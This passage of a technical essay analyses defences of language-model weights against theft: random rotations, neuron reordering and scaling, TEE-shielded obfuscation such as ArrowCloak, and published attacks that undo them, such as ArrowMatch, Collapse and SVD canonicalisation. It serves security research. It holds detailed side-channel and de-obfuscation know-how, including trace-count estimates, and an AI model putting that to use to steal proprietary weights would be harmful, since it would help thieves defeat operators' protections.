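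Ordinary numbers are harder to hide than numbers modulo 7. To hide the size of a weight completely, scaling would have to give a weight of 1 and a weight of 2 the same distribution. Factors between 1 and 2 would then need the same probability as factors between 2 and 4, between 4 and 8, and so on. Infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1, so no such distribution exists. The operator has to choose a limited range of factors, which leaks some information about the weight. With factors between 0.1 and 10, a weight of 2 is scaled to between 0.2 and 20, and a weight of 0.02 to between 0.002 and 0.2. These ranges meet only at 0.2, so one exact reading almost always distinguishes the two weights.

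Averaging also reveals the exact size of the original weight if a factor of 10 is as likely as a factor of 0.1, and likewise for every other factor and its inverse. The logarithms of the factors then average to zero, so the average logarithm of the transformed weight's size equals the logarithm of the original weight's size.

Positive scaling also leaves the sign of each neuron's total unchanged, which can expose the ratios between its weights. For example, a neuron with the weights 1 and −2 has a positive total whenever its first input is more than twice its second, so an attacker who finds the inputs at which the sign changes learns the ratio. The sign can leak strongly from integer hardware, because 1 (00000001) and −1 (11111111) differ in seven bits in the usual 8-bit format, whereas floating-point formats store the sign in a single bit. The up-projection also allows negative factors,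 which hide the sign but still reveal when a total is zero.

A uniformly random rotation comes much closer to a true mask. The rotated vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so it reveals only the original vector's length. For example, (3, 4) and (5, 0) become indistinguishable because both have length 5. For a row of 4,096 weights, the rotation leaks one number instead of 4,096.

A Hadamard rotation in which only the signs are random takes less computation but hides less. For example, (5, 0) and (3, 4) have the same length, but the rotation turns each number in the first into ±3.54 and each number in the second into ±4.95 or ±0.71. This difference usually shrinks in long vectors, unless a few large entries dominate. Rotating query–key pairs separately also hides less than rotating a whole row, because the length of each two-dimensional pair remains visible unless the operator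 rescales it too.

### What two rotated vectors reveal

Rotating the residual stream applies the same rotation R to every row that reads from it. The operator therefore cannot give each row its own rotation, and the relationships between rows stay the same.

Let u and v be two rows with d weights each, and let (Ru)ᵢ be the i-th number in the rotated row Ru. For a uniformly random rotation, the average product of matching numbers is:

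E[(Ru)ᵢ(Rv)ᵢ] = (u·v)/d

Applying the same rotation to two d-dimensional vectors u and v does not change their dot product, so the d products of matching coordinates still add up to u·v. A uniformly random rotation treats every position alike, so each product averages u·v/d. No published attack on neural-network weights seems to use this fact.

For example, u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1) have a dot product of 5. Without rotation, the product of their first numbers is 1·3 = 3. After a rotation by 90 degrees, the vectors become (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), and the product is 2. Rotations by 180 and 270 degrees give 3 and 2 again. The average of the four products is 2.5, half the dot product.

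A rotation is not a second-order mask, because an attacker who multiplies matching measurements and averages the products over many versions can estimate the dot product of two original rows. The dot products of every pair of rows, including each row with itself, would determine all the rows except for one shared rotation or reflection.

Larger matrices make this harder, but only for an attacker who measures a single position. Two unrelated rows are usually almost at right angles, with a cosine typically around 1/√d, so the average product is small compared with the individual numbers. If the noise in each measurement is k times as large as the numbers, with k well above 1, the attacker needs roughly k⁴d rotations before the average stands out from its random error. If the attacker can measure all d positions in every trace and add up the products, the signal grows by a factor of d and the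 noise only by √d. The attacker then needs only about k⁴ rotations, whatever the size of the matrix. The table uses k = 10.

| What the attacker combines | Rotations needed, d = 64 | Rotations needed, d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 640,000 | 41 million |
| All d positions | 10,000 | 10,000 |

An accurate estimate would take several times as many. A real GPU would also be much noisier, and the attacker would have to separate many simultaneous calculations and convert bit counts into values. Reordering the neurons would make the attack harder still, since u and v would no longer stay in the same place.

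These figures assume that the operator draws a new rotation for every measurement. If each rotation stays in place for 2,500 uses, the attacker can average 2,500 readings of each number, which reduces independent noise by a factor of 50. Noise that was 10 times the size of a weight falls to a fifth of the weight's size, so the attacker can read most of the rotated row from a single version. A rotation therefore behaves like a weak mask only when the operator replaces it very often.

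### The values that enter the activation function

Even a new rotation for every token would leave one set of values unprotected. When the operator rotates both a layer's input x and a row of its weights w, the row's total stays the same:

(Rw)·(Rx) = w·x

Rotating the vectors by a random angle randomises the partial sum but not the total. With the weights (1, 2) and the input (3, 1) from the last example, the chip calculates 3 and then 3 + 2 = 5. After a 90-degree rotation, it calculates 2 and then 2 + 3 = 5.

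The total cannot stay rotated, because the activation function needs its inputs in the original coordinates, although they can be reordered and, for some functions, rescaled. The chip therefore has to produce the original totals in every layer of every version of the model. A masked design avoids this by calculating the activation function on shares, which requires special circuits.

The gate is the most exposed part of a modern transformer's gated layer, because an operator can only reorder the gate's totals, but can also change the size and sign of the up-projection's totals. In the attention layers, the queries and keys change between versions, but the scores the chip calculates from them stay the same.

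If a chip leaks the totals, an attacker can measure them across all versions. A rotation would disrupt the standard correlation attack on the partial sums, but an attacker who can zero all the inputs except one could still use that attack on the total. Attackers rarely have that control over a language model, but the totals could reveal the weights even without it.

Suppose the attacker knows the inputs to a layer and can detect only the sign of one neuron's total z. If the inputs are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero, the correlation between the sign of z and the input xⱼ is:

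√(2/π) · wⱼ/|w|

Here |w| is the length of the row. This is a standard statistical result, but no published attack seems to apply it to rotated weights. Each input's correlation with the sign is proportional to its own weight, so the attacker can estimate each weight separately from one set of traces, without guessing the whole row.

For a typical weight in a row of 4,096, the correlation is about 0.0125. If the trace correlates with the sign of z at 0.05, it correlates with xⱼ at about 0.0006. The attacker would need roughly 2.6 million uses of the row for the signal to equal its random error, and about 100 times as many to estimate a weight to within 10%. At 1,000 tokens a second, that would take about three days, whether or not the rotation changed in the meantime.

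Several things make this attack harder in practice. A GPU computes thousands of totals at once, so the correlation with any one of them could be far below 0.05. A language model's activations are also correlated with one another, so the attacker would have to solve for all 4,096 weights together. Reordering the gate's neurons would spread each total over many places, with the same effect on trace counts as shuffling. The attacker also has to know the layer's inputs in their original coordinates. These come from an embedding table that may be secret, although the attacker would have a good starting point if the model was adapted from a public one.

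### How much a partial mask can help

An imperfect mask can still force an attacker to collect more traces. The closest experiment is in *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), where Kurian, Dubey and colleagues protected small networks on a Google Edge TPU. They trained several versions of each layer, and the device picked one version of each layer at random for every inference. The versions had similar accuracy but did not give identical outputs, so switching between them was not an output-preserving transformation.

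They measured leakage with a t-test that compares traces for one fixed input with traces for random inputs:

t = (μ_f − μ_r) / √(σ_f²/N_f + σ_r²/N_r)

Here μ is the average measurement, σ² its variance and N the number of traces, for the fixed and the random inputs. Evaluators usually treat a value beyond ±4.5 as evidence of leakage.

In a network with two layers and two versions of each, the highest t-value over 100,000 traces fell from 312 to 101 in the second layer, but only from 155 to 152 in the first. Since t grows with the square root of the number of traces, an evaluator would need about 9.5 times as many traces to detect the leakage in the second layer. That is still only about 200 traces, compared with about 20 before.

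A stronger configuration used eight versions trained to be very different from one another. Over 20,000 traces, it kept t-values below 4.5 for most of the second layer, although the peak was slightly higher. The first layer still reached 42. These figures look better partly because the test used fewer traces; with 100,000, the same leakage would give t-values about 2.2 times as high.

With two versions of each layer, the defence slowed the small network on this device from 2.2 to 7.5 milliseconds per inference. The Edge TPU cannot choose between stored weights directly, so it multiplies the unwanted versions by zero and adds the results. For convolutional layers, it runs every version and discards all but one of the outputs. Functional invariants would avoid this slowdown, because the chip would hold only one version at a time.

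Kurian and colleagues explain the improvement with a simple model of two equally likely versions, W_a and W_b:

t ≈ K / √(C‖W_a − W_b‖² + C₀)

K is the average signal, C and C₀ are constants for the device, and ‖W_a − W_b‖ is the distance between the versions. Switching between versions adds variance but leaves the average signal unchanged. According to the formula for more versions, the added variance soon levels off. At a fixed distance, an unlimited number of versions adds only twice as much variance as two versions, so t falls by a factor of at most √2. By this measure, an operator would gain more from making the versions very different than from having a huge number of them.

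The model assumes that the versions are small variations on a common average, which is not true of all functional invariants. A uniformly random rotation averages to zero, so it could remove much of the average signal from the partial sums as well as adding variance. Reordering the neurons preserves the average of their weights, and rotation doesn't change the totals entering the activation function. The benefit would therefore vary across the calculation, so a single t-value for a layer could be misleading.

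Combining defences should help more than using any one alone. If randomisation means a first-order attack needs 9.5 times as many traces, and added noise doubles the random error, the attack needs about 38 times as many in total. If the rotation also forces the attacker to use a second-order attack on the partial sums, doubling the noise alone multiplies the number of traces needed by 16. Shielding that halves the signal without reducing the noise has the same effect as doubling the noise. The activation totals remain a first-order target even with these defences, so an operator would benefit most from applying true masking there.

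*Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2021) gives some evidence that combining masking with shuffling works. Masking increased the product of chip area and running time by a factor of 4.7 to 5.4 and withstood first-order attacks with millions of traces. Adding shuffling then hindered a simple second-order attack. The coprocessor by Dubey and colleagues also allows an operator to mask only some layers, which they suggest for models in which only a few layers differ from a public version. The operator could then randomise the other layers.

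An experiment on a GPU could measure how much the transformations help. The fixed-versus-random test also detects leakage from the inputs, which Kurian and colleagues blame for the high values in their first layer. A better test, which nobody seems to have published, would run two models with different weights on the same inputs, randomise both at the same interval, and check whether their traces differ. The squared ratio of the t-values without and with randomisation would give the factor by which randomisation increases the traces needed for a first-order attack. Researchers would have to measure the partial sums and the activation totals separately, and repeat the test on products of measurements to detect second-order leakage.

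## Whether equivalent weights are as useful to a thief as the originals

A thief who copies one complete version of a transformed model can run, retrain or sell it without knowing which transformation the operator used. The defence can therefore only hinder a thief who has to combine pieces from different versions.

A physical attacker would probably end up with pieces from different versions of the weights. A probe covers only part of a chip, and a large model is spread over many chips, so the attacker would have to move the probe and collect the model over many intervals. How hard it is to join the pieces depends mainly on how many of the same weights the attacker has seen in more than one version.

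### How much a transformation can hide

There are 4,096! ways to order 4,096 neurons, so recording a random order takes log₂(4,096!), or about 43,000 bits. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of 16-bit weights holds about 268 million bits. Randomising the order therefore hides less than 11 bits per neuron, compared with the 65,536 bits in each neuron's weights.

Rotations can hide more. A rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 degrees of freedom, which is one in a plane, three in ordinary space and about 8.4 million in a residual stream of width 4,096. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) adds the freedom inside the attention heads and gives a total for the whole model:

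redundancy = 2·n_t·n_h·d_h² + ½(d_e − 1)(d_e − 2)

Here n_t is the number of layers, n_h the number of heads per layer, d_h the size of a head and d_e the width of the residual stream. The formula applies to a model with LayerNorm and without RoPE. With the dimensions of LLaMA-2 7B, it gives about 42 million.

RoPE leaves far less freedom to transform the queries and keys. According to *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026), these transformations have only G·D free parameters in a layer with RoPE and G key heads of size D, or 4,096 per layer in LLaMA-2 7B. The table adds up the continuous transformations available across the whole model.

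| Transformation of LLaMA-2 7B | Numbers the operator can choose |
|---|---|
| Rotation of the residual stream | 8.4 million |
| Changes to the values within each head | 16.8 million |
| Rotation and scaling of query–key pairs | 0.1 million |
| Scaling of the up-projection | 0.4 million |
| Total | 25.6 million, or 0.4% of the model's 6.7 billion weights |

*Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* (He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato, 2024) uses this redundancy to store models in less space. The program that writes the file interprets some of the data waiting to be stored as a rotation and applies it to the weights. The program that reads the file works out the rotation and so recovers the data. This saved 3–5% of the bits in models pruned with SliceGPT, which gives each layer two rotations of its own. An ordinary transformer has one rotation for the whole residual stream,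 and that rotation accounts for only about 0.1% of the numbers in LLaMA-2 7B.

A small secret can still be strong, since a 256-bit key can encrypt an entire model. But transformed weights work without the secret, unlike encrypted weights, which are useless without the key. The size of the secret is a better guide to how hard it is to join pieces of different versions. To convert one version into another, a thief has to find at most 25.6 million numbers and the order of the neurons, instead of 6.7 billion weights.

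### Converting every version to one form

Brown and colleagues canonicalise the queries and keys with the singular value decomposition. This decomposition writes any matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is zero everywhere off its diagonal.

The operator's secret matrix A gives W_Q′ = AW_Q and W_K′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀW_K. As in the attention scores, A cancels when the thief multiplies the two transformed matrices together:

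W_Q′ᵀW_K′ = W_QᵀW_K = UΣVᵀ

The product is the same in every version, so the thief gets the same Σ each time, and the same U and V apart from some signs. The thief then calculates W_Q* = W_Q′U and W_K* = W_K′V, which satisfy W_Q*ᵀW_K* = Σ.

Brown and colleagues point out that W_Q* and W_K* still depend on the secret matrix. W_Q* is AW_QU, where A mixes the rows of W_Q and U mixes its columns, so U cannot undo A. Two thieves who followed this procedure on different versions would get different matrices.

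The thief can avoid this by replacing the transformed matrices with new ones built from the decomposition alone, Σ^½Uᵀ for the queries and Σ^½Vᵀ for the keys. Their product is still UΣVᵀ, and neither contains A. In a model with RoPE, the thief would have to standardise each query–key pair separately, because RoPE does not allow arbitrary changes of coordinates. For example, the thief could rotate each pair until its first column of query weights points along the first axis, then rescale it so that the query and key weights have equal length.

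A similar method works for the residual stream. He and colleagues take a weight matrix W and find the eigenvectors of WᵀW, which are the directions that WᵀW stretches without turning. When the operator rotates W, the eigenvectors rotate with it, so they provide a standard set of axes. Each eigenvector can point either way along its axis, so a stream of width 4,096 leaves 4,096 signs to settle. He and colleagues stored the signs with the model, but a thief could set them by a rule, such as making the sum of each column positive.

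Random rotations were applied and then undone in 16-bit models with up to 13 billion weights, using an ordinary desktop processor. The perplexity of the pruned Llama-2-7B rose by 0.03 to 0.12, from starting values between 6.86 and 8.63. A thief with complete matrices can therefore undo a rotation with little computation and little damage to the model.

The thief still needs complete query and key matrices from the same interval. Otherwise, the two secret matrices do not cancel and the product is meaningless. Brown and colleagues' network thief meets this condition easily, because they can read everything on the server, convert it there and spend months sending out the results. Reading is slow for a physical attacker, who must recover both of a head's matrices within one interval before canonicalising it.

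### The experiment on Qwen

Brown and colleagues tested whether a thief could use canonicalised weights. They took the query and key matrices from one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, canonicalised them and inserted them into the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. Two extra matrices, R_Q and R_K, connected them to the rest of the smaller model. The researchers trained only R_Q and R_K to improve next-token prediction. Performance recovered within tens of training steps, including on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

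The full attack would then move the repaired layer back into a copy of the large model and repeat the process for the other layers. Brown and colleagues did not carry out this step, but they did try canonicalising every layer and retraining the whole model at once, which was much harder.

The single-layer result is limited evidence that the attack works, because the small model's other layers were intact and gave the new layer sensible inputs. The failure on the whole model is also limited evidence that the defence works. The canonicalised matrices multiply to Σ instead of UΣVᵀ, so training has to recover U and V for every head. But the thief has already calculated both and could keep them, or could use the matrices built from the decomposition, which need no retraining in a model without RoPE.

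Brown and colleagues also tried to make canonicalisation harder by adding a few large random errors to the weights. This increased the reconstruction error of the decomposition by nearly 50% but lowered the MMLU score by 6%. They expect that a sophisticated attacker could filter out the added errors.

### Joining pieces that overlap

A thief without complete matrices can still combine two versions of the weights if some of the same rows appear in both. Suppose each row has two numbers, the operator uses only rotations, and the thief has seen one row as (3, 4) in the first version and (−4, 3) in the second. The second version must then be rotated by 90 degrees relative to the first. Reversing that rotation shows that a row seen only in the second version as (−2, 1) was (1, 2) in the first.

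To recover a rotation in d dimensions, the thief needs d independent rows that appear in both versions. A standard calculation then finds the best-fitting rotation. With fewer rows, part of the rotation stays unknown. For example, if the thief has 2,048 shared rows in a stream of width 4,096, about 2.1 million of the rotation's 8.4 million degrees of freedom remain undetermined. The table gives the overlap needed for each transformation, taken separately.

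| What differs between the two versions | What the thief has to see in both |
|---|---|
| Order of the neurons | Enough of each neuron to recognise it |
| Scale of a neuron | One non-zero weight |
| Rotation and scaling of a query–key pair | One column of two weights |
| Values within a 128-number head | 128 independent columns |
| Rotation of a residual stream of width 4,096 | 4,096 independent rows |

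The whole model shares one rotation of the residual stream, so an overlap in any part of the model reveals the rotation used throughout. In LLaMA-2 7B, 4,096 rows are about 0.25% of the weights. The embedding table is a convenient source of them, because each row belongs to a known token and the operator's transformations don't reorder the tokens.

A physical attacker could use two probes. One would stay over the same part of the hardware and measure the same rows in every version, while the other would move around to collect other weights. The attacker would use the rows shared between versions to convert the newly collected weights into the coordinates of the first version. This works only if each version lasts long enough for the attacker to read thousands of complete rows.

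Sending the overlap uses up a network thief's bandwidth. In a model with a residual stream of width 16,384, the shared rows would take up 4.3 billion bits at 16-bit precision. The thief in Brown and colleagues' text-only scenario can send 4.8 billion bits a day, so a daily rotation would leave little capacity for anything else. Canonicalising on the server avoids this overhead.

If the operator only reorders and rescales neurons, a thief can combine whole neurons from different versions, even if the captured pieces don't overlap. This works because a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights move together, its scale factors cancel, and it can go anywhere in the layer. A thief who captures the neuron in one fixed position from each version will get some neurons more than once. Collecting all 11,008 neurons of a gated layer in LLaMA-2 7B this way would take about 109,000 versions on average, roughly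 ten times as many as without repeats. The operator therefore needs rotations to make the pieces incompatible.

### Recognising reordered neurons

Someone with another copy of the weights can search for the original order one neuron at a time. For a layer of 11,008 neurons, comparing every neuron in one copy with every neuron in the other takes only about 121 million comparisons. *TokenMark* (2024), which proposes a watermark based on permutations, argues that a large model has so many possible orders that an adversary could not restore the original. This would hold if the adversary had to guess the whole order at once, but not if they can match neurons individually.

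In *Find the Lady*, De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2024) reordered the neurons in one layer of each of nine image and video models, altered the weights and tried to restore the original order. Sorting neurons by the overall size of their weights failed after small changes because some sizes were nearly equal. In one network, the smallest gaps between neighbouring sizes were around 0.00001. They also learned a single test input to tell the neurons apart, but it misplaced 90% of them after only 1% more training.

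Their successful method matches each original neuron to the neuron in the altered layer with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The method put every neuron back in its place after additional training of up to 10% of the original length. It also worked with a lot of random noise, as the table shows for three of the models.

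| Noise compared with the spread of the weights | VGG16 | ViT | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 times as large | 99.9% | 99.6% | 57.3% |
| 10 times as large | 93.5% | 99.2% | 12.9% |

At the highest noise level, ViT misclassified 84% of images, yet almost all of its neurons were still recognisable. The method compares whole neurons, so the noise in thousands of weights averages out. It did worst on YOLO, an object detector, where it placed only 76% of neurons correctly even when the noise only equalled the spread of the weights.

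Fernandez and colleagues saw the same benefit from using more weights when they read their watermarks from noisy models. They identified 51% of the permutations using 100 rows of each matrix and 99.6% using the full matrices. In each case, they had to distinguish only 256 permitted permutations.

Both methods compare the altered layer with an exact original, which a physical attacker does not have. The attacker could instead compare two noisy versions with each other, but this tolerates less noise. For neurons with 4,096 independent weights, matching against an exact copy should work about 99% of the time when the noise is ten times the size of a weight. With two noisy copies, the noise can be only about three times the size of a weight. At that level the attacker still cannot read individual weights, but can match the neurons and average each neuron's measurements across versions.

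Cosine similarity fails if the operator has also rotated the residual stream, because the same neuron then has different weights in each version. The attacker would have to find the rotation first, for example from the embedding table. Another approach is to compare neurons by their activations instead of their weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test that matches the hidden activations of two models and detects a common origin even after someone has transformed the weights to avoid detection.

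### When no version is readable

If the operator changes the weights too quickly for the attacker to read a single row, the attacker still tends to measure the same parts of the chip every time, so the overlap is nearly complete and noise is the main obstacle. Mathematicians call this kind of problem multi-reference alignment:

yᵢ = gᵢ·f + εᵢ

Here f is the unknown signal, gᵢ is a different random transformation for each observation, and εᵢ is noise. Researchers meet this problem when they reconstruct a molecule from blurry microscope images taken at unknown angles. They can do this without working out the angle of each image by averaging quantities that do not depend on the angle, as long as those quantities together determine the signal.

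*Orbit recovery for spherical functions* (2025) states that when noise is high, the number of observations needed depends on the lowest-order average that identifies the signal. For first- and second-order averages, this number grows with noise as it does for first- and second-order attacks on masking. A third-order average uses products of three measurements, and doubling the noise multiplies the number of observations it needs by 64. For three-dimensional rotations of the signals studied in the paper, third-order averages are necessary whatever method the observer uses.

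Uneven random choices can make the thief's problem easier. Bendory, Edidin and colleagues (2021) proved in *Dihedral multi-reference alignment* that if a signal is randomly shifted and reflected, and some shifts and reflections are more likely than others, second-order averages are almost always enough to recover it. An operator should therefore choose every available transformation with equal probability.

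The dot products of rows that share a rotation are second-order averages, which is why the earlier estimate for them grew with the fourth power of the noise. Reordered neurons are harder to recover, because second-order averages mix all the neurons together. Recovering them resembles a variant of the recovery problem in which each observation comes from one of several unknown signals. *Orbit recovery for spherical functions* reports strong evidence that third-order averages can separate the signals in various settings.

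These rules give a rough estimate of how much re-randomisation slows an attacker down. Let N₀ be the number of uses over which an attacker must average readings of an unchanging weight for the noise to fall to the size of the weight. If the operator changes the weights every n uses, with n below N₀, the total number of uses needed grows by a factor of about N₀/n for a second-order attack and (N₀/n)² for a third-order attack. The table assumes an N₀ of one million and a rate of 1,000 tokens a second.

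| When the operator changes the weights | Second-order attack | Third-order attack |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Every 60 seconds | 4.6 hours | 3.2 days |
| After every 2,500-token request | 4.6 days | 5 years |
| After every token | 32 years | 32 million years |

The first row is for an ordinary first-order attack, which is possible because the weights never change. All the times are optimistic for the attacker, because they ignore constant factors and assume that the attacker can turn each measurement into a noisy estimate of one transformed weight, which is difficult on a GPU. N₀ is also unknown for a data-centre chip. But the comparison between rows suggests that changing the weights slightly too fast for an attacker to read them only slows the attack. To block it, the operator would have to change them hundreds or thousands of times faster than that.

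### Secret coordinates in published models

In *Secret Coordinates*, a 2026 report for a course at MIT, Choi considers applying the same transformations to weights that a developer publishes. The developer keeps the transformation as a secret key. Everyone can run the model, but only someone with the key knows the coordinates in which certain edits are simple.

One such edit strengthens or weakens individual features, which means multiplying by a diagonal matrix. For example, diag(1, −1) changes two features by equal and opposite amounts. If the developer has rotated the features by 45 degrees, the same edit becomes [[0, 1], [1, 0]], whose diagonal entries are all zero. Choi proves that for d features and a uniformly random rotation, the best diagonal edit in the published coordinates captures on average 2/(d + 2) of the intended change, excluding any part that scales all features equally.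 With 4,096 features, this is about 0.05%.

An editor who can change the whole matrix avoids the problem. LoRA builds its extra weights as a product of two thin matrices. It works equally well in any coordinates because the transformed edit has the same rank, meaning the number of independent directions it changes. Choi concludes that secret coordinates "break locality, not rank". Choi also lists full retraining, canonicalisation and alignment with a public reference model as ways around the scheme, but does not test the last two.

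Likewise, someone who steals a model may be unable to use edits that other people designed for the original coordinates, but can still retrain the model for new purposes. Choi also suggests choosing transformations that stretch some directions far more than others, which slows retraining by standard methods. On a deployed model, such transformations could increase the rounding errors described earlier.

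### Exact weights or similar behaviour

A thief may be satisfied with a model that behaves like the original, even if its weights are neither identical nor equivalent. Adnan Siraj Rakin, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, argues on the blog Computer Architecture Today that this is the realistic goal. He considers exact recovery of a large network practically impossible with existing side channels. He thinks attackers should look for coarse information, such as the signs of the weights, how many are zero and how many bits each one uses, and fill in the rest by training.

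Brown and colleagues' compression experiments show how imprecise stolen weights can be while remaining useful. The researchers compressed two versions of Qwen2, then briefly retrained the smaller one on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the number used to train it originally, and the larger one on 50 million.

| Model | Bits kept for each weight | MMLU score after retraining | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
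| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 55.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 54.9 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 48.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 65.5 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 48.5 | 70.5 |

A 1.5-billion-weight model that started from random weights and had the same retraining scored 25.6, about what guessing would give, so the stolen information was essential. If weights behave like independent draws from a bell curve, 1.15 bits per weight cannot reduce the typical error below about 45% of a weight's typical size. A physical attacker who could accept errors that large would need about one-twentieth as many measurements as one who wanted each weight to within 10%. The larger model lost much more of its score, although it also had far less retraining.

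This tolerance weakens the defence because the operator has to change the weights before a thief obtains even rough values, and because a thief who joins pieces from different versions can accept some errors in the rotation between them. Retraining also requires suitable data. Rakin notes that attackers may not have part of the original training set, but Brown and colleagues used public datasets.

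Some thieves may not need the weights, because they can train their own model on the original's answers, which output-preserving transformations leave unchanged. Brown and colleagues note that models copied this way usually perform much worse than the original, so the weights are still worth stealing.

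## When the observer can read the transformed data in full

Most of the estimates so far depend on how noisy an attacker's measurements are. In research on a related defence, attackers read the transformed weights directly from memory, without noise, so the results show what an attacker with a perfect probe could learn.

The research concerns companies that install their models on customers' devices, where a customer may want to copy the model. Many processors have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents other software should not be able to read. However, TEEs on phones and laptops are slow and have little memory. Wang, Dong and colleagues note in *Game of Arrows* (2025) that running a whole language model inside one can take up to 50 times as long as running it outside.

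In TEE-shielded inference, the TEE therefore shares the work with a GPU that the customer can read. It applies a secret transformation O to a weight matrix W and gives the GPU only the result, W̃. The GPU multiplies the layer's inputs X by W̃, and the TEE applies a recovery step R to get the correct answer:

W̃ = O(W), R(XW̃) = XW

The TEE then applies the activation function and sends the next layer's inputs to the GPU. Unlike with functional invariants, the TEE removes the transformation after each layer, so the designer can use transformations that would not cancel inside the network. The totals entering the activation function also stay inside the TEE, whereas a chip using functional invariants has to produce them where the observer can read them. But data has to travel between the TEE and the GPU at every layer.

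### Matching against a public model

The recovery step has to take much less computation than the multiplication itself, or the TEE could simply do the multiplication. Wang and colleagues compared eight earlier schemes and found that all but one relied mainly on operations that take little computation, such as reordering and rescaling neurons. These operations don't change the ratios between a neuron's weights.

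Suppose a company starts from a public model in which one neuron has the weights (3, 4), and further training changes them to (3.1, 3.9). The TEE multiplies them by 0.5 and moves the neuron to another place, so the GPU holds (1.55, 1.95). The attacker compares this pair with the weights of every neuron in the public model. Its cosine similarity is 0.9996 with (3, 4) but only 0.03 with another public neuron, (4, −3), so the attacker knows which neuron it came from. The attacker then scales the pair to the length of (3, 4) and gets about (3.11, 3.91), very close to the secret weights (3.1, 3.9).

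Real models behave the same way, because further training changes the directions very little. Across three models and four datasets, Wang and colleagues measured an average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) of 0.0006 between a trained neuron and its public original. The distance to the next most similar public neuron was 0.80.

Their attack, ArrowMatch, matches the neurons, estimates their lengths from the public model, and then briefly trains the result on less than 1% of the original training data. In tests on four small models against five schemes, it put at least 99.98% of the neurons back in their original places. The table shows how accurately the copies sort images into 100 classes (ViT) and recognise whether a film review is positive (the three language models).

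| Model | Copy made from unprotected weights | Copies made by ArrowMatch, across five schemes | Copy made without the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 93% | 87–90% | 44% |
| BERT-Base | 92% | 90–92% | 55% |
| GPT2-Base | 91% | 89–90% | 49% |
| GPT2-XL | 95% | 95% | 67% |

The schemes looked secure in earlier evaluations because those evaluations tested a much weaker attack, in which the attacker trains the transformed weights without first matching them. Copies of GPT2-XL made this way scored between 49% and 51%, no better than guessing. One of the five schemes, TSQP, also trains the secret model to differ from the public one, but too large a difference reduces the secret model's accuracy. ArrowMatch's copy of the TSQP-protected GPT2-XL still scored 95%.

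### Why a public relative weakens any such scheme

If a related model's weights are public, the thief knows roughly what every original weight was, so the only large unknown is the transformation. Each weight gives one approximate equation, so a thief attacking LLaMA-2 7B would have about 260 equations for each number the operator can choose in the continuous transformations.

Rotations are vulnerable too, even though they change the direction of every neuron. If a related model is public, a thief has an approximate copy of every row before the theft begins. Comparing these copies with the stolen rows lets the thief calculate the rotation, with small errors where further training changed the weights. By contrast, a thief joining two stolen versions needs thousands of rows that appear in both.

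A developer that trains its model from scratch and publishes no related model avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues suggest that simple reordering and rescaling may still be adequate in that case. The developer would also have to keep earlier versions secret, since an observer could use a leaked version as the reference.

### ArrowCloak and the attack on it

Wang and colleagues responded to their own attack with ArrowCloak, which adds a secret vector v to every neuron as well as rescaling and reordering them. A neuron with weights wᵢ becomes:

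w̃ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers chosen for each neuron, and v is a secret combination of all the neurons' weights in the layer. For example, with w = (3, 4), v = (2, −1), p = 2 and q = 3, the GPU holds (12, 5), which points in a different direction from (3, 4). For the input (1, 1), the GPU returns 17. The TEE calculates the dot product of the input and v, which is 1, subtracts 3·1 from 17 and divides by 2. This gives 7, the correct total for (3, 4).

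All the neurons in a layer share one v, so the TEE calculates that product only once for each input. On a computer with an Intel TEE, GPT2-XL took 6.4 seconds per sample with ArrowCloak, compared with 23.3 seconds inside the TEE and 4.3 seconds when the GPU received unprotected weights. With ArrowCloak in place, ArrowMatch's copy of GPT2-XL scored 60%, below the 67% reached without the weights.

Wang and colleagues argue that undoing ArrowCloak is an instance of learning with errors, which cryptographers believe is hard. The problem is to solve linear equations whose answers contain small random errors. In ArrowCloak, the differences between the public and secret weights act as the errors. However, a security proof would have to show that anyone who breaks ArrowCloak could also solve the hard problem in general. Writing ArrowCloak in the form of the problem doesn't show this, because its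 instances may be unusually easy. ArrowCloak's secret matrix also has far more structure than is usual in learning with errors. In a layer of width 768, the matrix has almost 590,000 entries, but the TEE builds them from an ordering and about 2,300 secret numbers.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) exploited this structure in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. Adding multiples of v changes a neuron's weights only in the direction of v. Suppose v is (0, 0, 1), and the TEE turns the weights (3, 4, 1) into 2·(3, 4, 1) + 5·(0, 0, 1) = (6, 8, 7). An attacker who works out v can ignore the third number, and the other two, (6, 8), still point in the same direction as (3, 4). In a layer of width 768, adding multiples of v hides only one direction out of 768.

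Their attack, Collapse, also works against *LoRO*, a defence by Xiong, Sun and colleagues that hides the weights under a mask with a few such directions instead of one. In tests on four models with up to 1.5 billion weights, Collapse produced accurate copies despite these defences. Like ArrowMatch, it uses a public base model and a little training data.

Collapse benefits from re-randomisation. The TEE changes its key every few rounds so that an attacker cannot collect many observations under one key, but each change gives the attacker another observation of the same weights. Collapse gathers observations under several keys, lines up their neurons, and combines them to work out the mask.

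Adding independent random numbers to every weight would hide the weights well, but Zhou and colleagues explain that designers avoid it because the TEE would have to calculate XR to remove the mask R, which takes as much work as calculating XW. Any mask that takes little work to remove must have some structure, which an attacker can look for. Zhou's team proposes a stronger scheme that mixes the rows and columns of each weight matrix. It reduced the copies to about the accuracy an attacker could reach without the weights, but they tested it only against Collapse in its existing form and don't claim that it would resist other attacks.

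### What happens when secret noise comes from a fixed stock

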